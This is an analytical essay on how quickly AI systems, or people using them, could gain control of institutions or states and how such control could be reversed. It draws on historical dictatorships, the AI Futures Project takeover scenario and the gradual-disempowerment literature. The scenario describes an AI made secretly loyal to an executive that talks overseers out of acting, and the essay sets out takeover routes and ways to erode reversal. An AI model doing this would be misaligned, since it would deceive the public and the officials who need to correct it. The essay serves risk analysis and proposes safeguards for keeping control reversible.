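| Human | 3 | 15 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 | 15 | 16.5 | 1.09 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.3 | 15 | 15.3 | 1.18 |
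| Instant | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1.2 |

Instant planning would shorten the route only to 15 months. Halving the waits while people plan at their usual speed would shorten it to 10.5 months, 1.7 times as fast as the original route. On these figures, a human who found a quicker procedure would finish sooner than an AI system that followed the slow one.

Slow procedures don't always protect the public from someone seeking control, because they can also delay that person's opponents. If a president can appoint an adviser in a day but a court takes seven months to rule on whether the appointment was lawful, the delay helps the adviser.

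### How the waits could shrink

Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that the size of the job grows with the computing power available. Similarly, an AI system that could plan one campaign for power in an afternoon might plan 50 and pursue them all during the same 18 months.

Some waits can also run at the same time. If the 15 months consist of independent waits of four, five and six months, they take only six months together. With instant planning, the whole route then takes six months, a third of the original time. But many waits have to come in order. For example, a candidate cannot appoint ministers until she has won the election.

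Pursuing several routes also shortens the average wait for one to open. Suppose that a route has a 10 per cent chance of opening in any half-year, for example because a minister resigns. Someone who relies on that route alone will wait five years on average. With ten such independent routes, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one opens in the first half-year, and the average wait falls to about nine months. However, using more routes also makes it more likely that opponents will notice one. If each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of exposure in a half-year, the chance that at least one is exposed is 40 per cent.

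Some institutions have short procedures. A company whose founder holds most of the votes can replace its chief executive in a day, and a president can sign an executive order in less. If planning takes three months and required waiting periods take two, instant planning cuts the total from five months to two, making the process 2.5 times as fast. AI therefore makes the most difference to speed where procedures are already short, including in countries where few people or bodies can veto a decision. However, a board that can appoint someone in a day can usually dismiss them just as quickly.

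Emergency powers can remove delays by letting a government act first and face scrutiny later. Fire destroyed much of the German parliament building on 27 February 1933, and the next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree suspending many civil liberties. In a similar crisis, an AI adviser that could draft a decree within minutes would have an advantage over critics who needed a week to study it, though someone with the authority to declare an emergency would still have to sign the decree.

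### How long Hitler and Stalin took

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 23 March, 52 days later, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Nazis and their coalition partner held 340 seats and needed 359 of the 538 votes cast, so Hitler could move this fast only because other parties voted for the act. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, judges regarded his government as legitimate and did not challenge the law.

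After these 52 days, Hitler still lacked full control of the state, because Hindenburg was president and the army had political power of its own. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law on the Head of State of the German Reich* describes how Hitler dealt with both. In the summer of 1934 he ordered the murder of the leaders of the SA, his party's stormtroopers, partly because the generals distrusted them. In return, the generals promised him their support. On 1 August, as Hindenburg lay dying, the cabinet issued a law merging the offices of president and chancellor. Hindenburg died the next day, about 18 months after he had appointed Hitler chancellor.

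Stalin took much longer. He became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, which gave him great influence over party appointments. He then defeated his rivals one group at a time, often in alliance with people he later turned on. Leon Trotsky lost control of the army in 1925 and was expelled from the party in 1927 and from the country in 1929. By the end of that year Nikolai Bukharin, the last major rival, had lost his seat on the party's ruling committee. Filling posts and outmanoeuvring colleagues took Stalin seven years, even though he did not have to wait for a national election in that time.

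Both men also had years of preparation behind them. Hitler joined what became the Nazi Party in 1919, more than 13 years before he became chancellor. He tried to take power much faster in 1923 through an armed coup in Munich, but it failed and he went to prison. By July 1932 his party was the largest in parliament. The 52 days were therefore the last stage of a long rise, and he already had a mass party and a private army when they began. Stalin had been a Bolshevik for nearly two decades before 1922 and already sat on the party's highest committees.

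Two successful cases also cannot show how long such a rise normally takes, because successful attempts are likely to be faster than average. Suppose that half of all attempts need two years and half need ten, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of being stopped in any year. About 64 per cent of the fast attempts would succeed, but only 11 per cent of the slow ones. About six in seven successes would therefore be fast, even though only half of all attempts were.

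### A scenario for 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for an earlier scenario called AI 2027, published a story in October 2025 about how a single person might gain control with the help of AI. Its main character is the chief executive of OpenBrain, an invented American company with the world's best AI. The institutional steps are as follows:

| Date | What happens |
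|---|---|
| July 2027 | The chief executive fears that the government will take over OpenBrain or regulate it heavily. |
| August 2027 | He uses his authority inside the company to have its AI made secretly loyal to him. |
| Rest of 2027 | The president sets up a committee of officials and company representatives to oversee OpenBrain. The chief executive gets a seat but loses his special access. The AI talks other members out of seeking more power. |
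| Early 2028 | The company and the committee lobby for a single national AI project. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. |
| Late 2028 | The government, the armed forces and businesses adopt the AI widely. A politician close to the chief executive wins the presidential election. |
| After the election | The new president makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him and rules from behind the president, as a shogun ruled from behind the emperor. |

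In the story, 16 months pass between the chief executive's first worries and the election. Most of the steps use quick procedures. An executive order creates the committee, an existing law sidelines the rival companies, and a special adviser does not need the Senate's consent. The only long wait is for the election, which happens to come at a convenient time. If the same events had begun in early 2029, the chief executive would have had to win over a president already in office or wait almost four years for the next election.

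The story depends on four assumptions. The first is that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend. The second is that checking what goals a system has is harder, so nobody discovers the secret loyalty. The third is that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and the fourth is that the chief executive wants power badly enough to take it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges some tension between the first two, since it is hard to see how developers could be sure they had instilled a goal they cannot check for. The story also takes its very fast technical progress from AI 2027, although the group expects the same dynamics on other timelines.

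Even granting all this, the favoured candidate has to win. If help from AI multiplied a candidate's odds by ten, a 1 per cent chance of winning would rise to only about 9 per cent, but a 30 per cent chance would rise to about 81 per cent. The chief executive would therefore need a candidate who was already a serious contender, and in the scenario he has one, a member of a previous administration.

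Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over. These are guesses that cover every way it could happen, at any date, so the chance of this particular sequence in these months must be far lower. The scenario shows which institutions would have to act, and in what order, but its timetable is invented and is not evidence that real institutions would follow it. The group thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a takeover, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

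### The case for decades

In the scenario, the government, army and economy adopt a new AI within months in late 2028. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would consider this the least believable part. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, even if the technology itself improves very quickly.

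They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity at first. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, and only once owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity, hired differently and given workers more autonomy.

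Where mistakes can cause serious harm, organisations have further reasons to go slowly. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

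Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten. In a ministry, it might include which official really handles a problem and which minister will object, and an AI system would find it hard to run the ministry without it. A new system has to learn it on the job, separately in each organisation, and often without permission to share what it learns.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

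*AI as Normal Technology* leaves open two ways control could be gained faster. It excludes military AI, and armies are among the institutions that matter most for control of a state. It also says its view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would save an office much of the work of setting up and learning a new system, but it would not make elections happen sooner.

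### What adoption looks like in 2026

By some measures, people have taken up AI faster than any comparable technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has spread faster in the United States than personal computers or the internet did. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but fewer than a tenth do in many poorer countries. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from a company that sells AI, says that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023.

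Figures for business depend heavily on what counts as adoption. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites a survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their work in 2025. It distinguishes this from integration, where AI is part of a regular process. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) applies its own scoring system to America's largest listed companies and finds that adoption has more than quadrupled from 5 per cent in 2022. Technology companies account for much of the rise, while adoption elsewhere is slow but accelerating.

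Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high adoption figures can overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a speculative paper on voice input, says that individual doctors took up AI note-taking within months, while institutions needed 18 to 24 months to change how they kept records. The paper is weak support for exact figures, but it is plausible that institutions changed more slowly than individual doctors.

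Slow growth so far does not show that growth will stay slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that effects may arrive gradually at first without following the course of earlier technologies. A rise from 5 to 20 per cent is two doublings, and two more would reach 80 per cent. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), growth could speed up if more capable systems adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own introduction. The same paper calls the present evidence mixed, because people have taken up AI very quickly but its effects do not yet show in the economy as a whole.

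A government department can also give all its staff access to AI at once, as the US health department did with Claude. It takes longer for work to become dependent on a system, as it did at the Pentagon. These cases don't show how quickly governments in general are adopting AI, or how often officials act on its output.

The figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations change more slowly than individuals. But an average across the economy may be the wrong measure of how quickly an AI could gain control. A prime minister and 50 senior staff could come to rely on an AI adviser in a few months while most of the country's hospitals and factories went on as before. Slow organisations would still limit what the adviser could do with its influence, because a prime minister's order to a tax office takes effect only as fast as the office can carry it out.

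Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has outperformed professional canvassers at raising donations, but this counts only slightly against the prediction because they had already objected that people often give to charity willingly.

### Ranges for influence, authority and control

Different degrees of power would take very different lengths of time to gain. The ranges below are judgements, and the third is the least certain. They assume that the AI systems are good enough to earn a leader's trust and that opponents do not stop the attempt.

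| Degree of power | Estimated time | What the evidence supports | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over a decision | Minutes to months | Text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes changed opinions on policy | That officials with a stake in the outcome would move as easily |
| Real authority in one institution | Six months to three years | Some institutions have built AI into their work in about two years | That reliance would turn into a say over important decisions, and that six months could be enough |
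| Control of a state, starting from high office | One to ten years | Hitler took about 18 months and Stalin about seven years | That an AI system or its user would face similar obstacles |

An emergency could shorten the last range to a few months, if the army and the courts went along with it. Starting from outside government would normally add years, as it did for Hitler. The company behind a widely used AI adviser might avoid much of that delay, because ministries that had bought the adviser for ordinary reasons would already have completed procurement, security checks and the first months of building trust. The company could then change the adviser's aims in all of those ministries with a single update.

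## How far such control could be reversed

A second update could undo the one that let a company steer every ministry's adviser. But someone would first have to find out what the company had done, and then either make the company undo it or switch suppliers. The reversal time is the time between deciding to take power back and having done so. It was about seven months for the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Reversal time excludes the period before anyone decides to act, which can be much longer.

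### Five conditions for taking power back

To take power back from an AI system, or from a person who uses one, people must notice that they have lost it and want it back. They also need the legal means, another way to do the work, and staff who will carry out the order. The routes to power weaken different conditions:

| Condition | What weakens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People notice | Drafts and summaries that leave things out | A minister never sees the option she would have chosen |
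| They want power back | Persuasion, or trust in an adviser | A leader keeps an adviser because it is usually right |
| They have the legal means | Authority that a law or contract protects | A city needs its lenders' consent to replace the system that sets its tolls |
| They can do the work another way | Indispensability | Nobody else can run the tax system |
| Others obey the order | AI that replaces officials and soldiers | The army's machines answer to somebody else |

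A reversal fails if any of the five conditions is missing. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, there is only about a 33 per cent chance that all five hold. People who tried once a year, with an independent 33 per cent chance each time, would have an 86 per cent chance of succeeding within five years. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a contract that prevents removal this year will probably prevent it next year too. But the obstacle can also disappear suddenly, as the one protecting Robert Moses did when his bondholders accepted a better offer.

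### Two faulty systems that governments trusted

Horizon and Robodebt were automated systems with no aims of their own, yet each did harm for years after people had complained about it. Horizon was an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office from 1999. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the local postmaster liable and often prosecuted. *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, an article in The Independent, says about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted.

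Postmasters raised concerns about the Post Office's Horizon system more than two decades before a public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, according to Asian Voice's *Post Office scandal* (2025). Prosecutions based on the system's figures had largely stopped by 2015. In December 2019 the High Court found that earlier versions of Horizon had been unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions. In 2025 the Post Office was still using a later version of Horizon, though it no longer treated the system's figures as proof of theft.

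The postmasters noticed the problem at once, but each could see only their own branch. The Post Office and Fujitsu could compare branches but had reasons not to admit a fault. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that senior people at the Post Office knew of bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and most of that evidence was in records the postmasters could not see.

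Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having earned that much while she was on benefits, and could demand money she didn't owe.

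*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who objected in 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, that nobody had tested the proposal with policy experts, lawyers or outsiders. A director shared her reservations but felt under time pressure to push it forward. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so it continued for almost three years after its faults were widely known.

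Ministers had adopted Robodebt as a budget measure, which gave them a financial reason to keep it. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* also traces how officials set aside concerns about its legality. In 2019 the government cancelled one claimant's debt before the Federal Court could rule on it, but in a second case the court declared a debt raised under the scheme unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that the government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

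In both cases most of the delay came before the decision to stop. Ending Robodebt's reliance on averaging took little more than an announcement. The people who noticed the errors had to rely on others to stop the system, and those others did not want to know. A misaligned system might likewise stay in place for years if its errors harmed people whom ministers rarely heard from. Ministers would have a much stronger reason to investigate a system that was taking power from them.

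### Users who wanted a model back

People may also resist the removal of a system because they like it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that these users had wanted more time to move tasks, such as generating creative ideas, to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for telling people what they wanted to hear.

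OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after bringing it back. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people still liked it, because only paying subscribers could choose it. OpenAI said that newer models had made the change easier. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products.

GPT-4o did nothing to organise its defenders. Throughout the episode OpenAI had the legal right to remove the model, other models to offer and staff who would carry out the decision. The only obstacle was its reluctance to upset its customers, which it overcame within months. A government might find it harder to remove a system if its own ministers were attached to it.

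### How often countries recover from autocratic rule

The best figures on reversing control of a whole state concern human rulers. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) examines periods since 1900 in which a country became significantly less democratic. It calls such a decline a U-turn if a move back towards democracy closely followed it and was linked to it. Of 198 declines up to 2023, 102 (52 per cent) became U-turns. In the last 30 years the share was 73 per cent. About 90 per cent of U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

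A country can make a U-turn without ever being a democracy, by going from a mild autocracy to a harsh one and back. Declines that began in democracies are more relevant here, and Nord and Lindberg (2025) count 99 of them in a policy brief based on the same research. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of those whose outcome is known, but 46 per cent of the declines ended in a U-turn after a breakdown, on average within five years of the start of the decline. This average covers only countries that recovered, so it doesn't show how long the others might take to recover.

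Elections have been the usual way to remove such rulers before democracy broke down, as in Poland in 2023. Where it had already broken down, recovery often involved mass protests, a united opposition, the courts and pressure from abroad. Legislatures could do very little once a decline had started. Nord and Lindberg also suggest that acting within one electoral cycle, or four to six years, is critical.

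Democratic recoveries have become much less durable. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines whether countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back kept their recovered level of democracy for at least five years. Before 1994, about 82 per cent did. Since then, only Malawi and Mali have, roughly one in ten of about 20 cases, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The exact share is uncertain with so few recent cases, but the fall is too large to be explained by that imprecision.

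The two studies are compatible because Nord and colleagues measure whether a country returns to its earlier state, while Bianchi and colleagues measure whether it stays there. Someone who lost power over a government might therefore have a good chance of regaining it but a poor chance of keeping it.

### What outlasts removal

The first reason Bianchi and colleagues give for these relapses is the people a defeated ruler leaves in office. Poland's Law and Justice party filled the constitutional court with its supporters. After the party lost power in 2023, the court obstructed the new government's attempts to make the public media independent, and a president allied with the party could veto laws. In Brazil, the number of military personnel in senior government posts rose by 438 under President Jair Bolsonaro.

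The effects of an AI adviser would outlast its removal. If a president chose ten judges on its advice and 4 per cent of judges retired each year, about five of the ten would still be on the bench after 17 years. Laws it had drafted would stay in force until a legislature repealed them, and the government might have to pay compensation to leave contracts it had recommended. A new government might not know which decisions the adviser had influenced unless officials had kept records of its advice.

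The government would also face a choice that Bianchi and colleagues describe for elected reformers. It could follow the usual procedures and risk years of obstruction by hostile appointees, or it could break the rules to dismiss them quickly, which would weaken the rules that should restrain the next ruler.

Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. If an office stops training people to do a job by hand and a tenth of those who can do it leave each year, 59 per cent of them will remain after five years and 35 per cent after ten. Those who remain may be out of practice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a cycle in which delegation erodes people's abilities until they can no longer challenge the decisions they delegated. An office can train new staff, but this takes longer once nobody is left to teach them.

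A successor may not want to undo everything. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by campaigning against authoritarian rule, then set off a constitutional crisis in 2018 by replacing his prime minister with the former president he had defeated. Bianchi and colleagues find that new governments often keep the powers their predecessors gathered. A politician who ousted a rival for using AI to dominate the state might also keep the AI and give it new instructions.

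### Whether AI would be harder to remove than a dictator

Human rulers age, quarrel with their allies and die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and the country held free elections less than two years later. An AI system's rule would not end this way, since its owner could keep running it for decades. Copies of one system might also avoid the quarrels that split a dictator's supporters. A person who ruled with the help of AI would still die, but could leave an obedient system to a chosen heir.

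*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that past rulers also needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders. Many of the recoveries in the U-turn figures depended on such people. If AI did their work, reversal would be harder than the figures indicate.

In other ways an AI system is easier to remove. A new president has to replace hostile officials one at a time, but a company can withdraw every copy of a model it hosts in a single day. The system also needs data centres, electricity and, for now, people to maintain them. The figures therefore apply best to a person who uses AI to rule through human staff, and least well to a system that controls automated forces.

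### The argument that the loss could be permanent

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests both because people steer them openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. A government that needs educated workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers has to give them some of what they want.

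AI could weaken this dependence by doing work that people do now. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded mainly by oil, which rely less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Suppose workers provide 80 per cent of a government's revenue. If half of them strike, the government loses 40 per cent of its income. If workers provide only 10 per cent and taxes on AI companies provide the rest, the same strike costs it 5 per cent. The workers still have the right to strike and vote, but they have less bargaining power.

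People might try to use their influence in one area to protect their position in another. For example, they could vote for the state to share out the profits of AI. But they would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to lobby against such laws and change public opinion. Losing influence over the economy could therefore weaken people's influence over politics and culture.

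Competition can also give companies and countries sensible reasons to hand a few more decisions to AI systems. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fear falling behind its rivals. The AI systems may follow their instructions correctly at every step, so better control of each system would not solve the problem.

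Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of control could become "effectively irreversible". The process they describe could weaken all five conditions for reversal at once. Economic growth might hide the loss, and a culture shaped by AI might make people content with it. Laws might become too complex for people to use without AI, people might no longer know how to do the work, and automated police might stop any revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

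Each of these changes would make reversal harder, but the argument does not show that all of them would happen or that they would last. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, and note that a low value measures people's influence only when the assessment is made. A society could score 0.1 in one decade and recover in the next.

### Objections to this argument

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this one include the feedback that speeds up the loss of human control but omit the feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs or status form a view of what has happened to them, find others who share it, and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The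 workers who now fear for their jobs are often highly skilled, which may help them to organise.

Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong protection for workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. If one country kept people in charge of its institutions, the loss would not be global, and other countries could copy that country's approach.

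This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into permanent disempowerment without resisting, but a weaker reason to expect their resistance to succeed, since the direct effects of the English machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect that AI might let a state predict and suppress it. They also argue that a country that limited AI might become poorer and weaker than its rivals. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, because strikes and protests have the best chance while employers still need workers and governments still need human police.

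The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that this danger is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power, partly because people may be able to deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas a coup may be obvious only when it is too late. Horizon and Robodebt somewhat weaken this argument, because the responsible organisations took years to correct harm that many people had seen. But neither stopped courts, journalists and politicians from eventually acting.

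The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI might be good. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims could give them more control over what happens to them. A patient who asks a good surgeon to operate gives up control of the operation to get the result she wants. The argument holds as long as the AI's aims match people's own and people can change their minds, so it supports revocable delegation better than irrevocable delegation.

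Another critic, commenting on the online post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, thinks the problem would be solved by corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off. Such systems would greatly help with the last of the five conditions, because they would obey an order to stop. But somebody would still have to give that order, and a president who benefited from the arrangement might not. A company might also hold back if it feared that its competitors would keep their systems running.

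### How institutions can keep reversal possible

Fixed-term contracts force an institution to reconsider its AI system even if nobody has noticed a problem. A ministry could contract for a system for two years and then have to invite new bids. The current supplier would have an advantage because staff knew its system, but the ministry would at least have to look at the alternatives.

If a law that puts an AI system in charge has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a vote to renew it, instead of its opponents having to win a vote to repeal it. Suppose that a president and two chambers must all agree before a law can change, and that each has an independent 40 per cent chance of being under the influence of someone who wants to keep the AI system in charge. If the law has no expiry date, repeal needs all three to be free of that influence, and the chance of that is about 22 per cent.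 If the law lapses unless all three renew it, any one of them can end the arrangement, and the chance that at least one is free is about 94 per cent.

This advantage disappears if the same actor controls everyone who has to renew the law. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was due to expire after four years. By then Hitler controlled parliament, which renewed it in 1937 and 1939. An expiry date can also help the supplier if the institution has no substitute. A government that would be unable to collect taxes the day after the contract ended will probably renew it on whatever terms it can get.

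The institution therefore needs a working alternative, which might be a second AI system, trained staff or both. A second system protects it from depending on one supplier, while staff who can do the most important work by hand also protect it from a fault that affects every system. The staff need not be able to do all the work. A tax office could get through a difficult month by collecting from large employers first and postponing complicated refunds.

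An office can test whether it can manage without AI by regularly working without it. If the office does half as much on those days, having one in every 20 working days would reduce its output by 2.5 per cent, but managers would learn which tasks stop and which staff no longer know what to do. They should also practise withdrawing the system's access to accounts and data, and have someone other than its supplier confirm that the access has ended. OpenAI has had regular practice at the simpler task of retiring models. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than a month after GPT-4o.

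All this costs money every year, and in most years it will seem to have achieved nothing. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect companies to evade legal limits on AI more often as the limits become more expensive. An office under pressure to save money could easily cancel its practice days or dismiss the staff who know how to work without AI. A legislature could make this harder by requiring practice days and having an independent auditor report the results.
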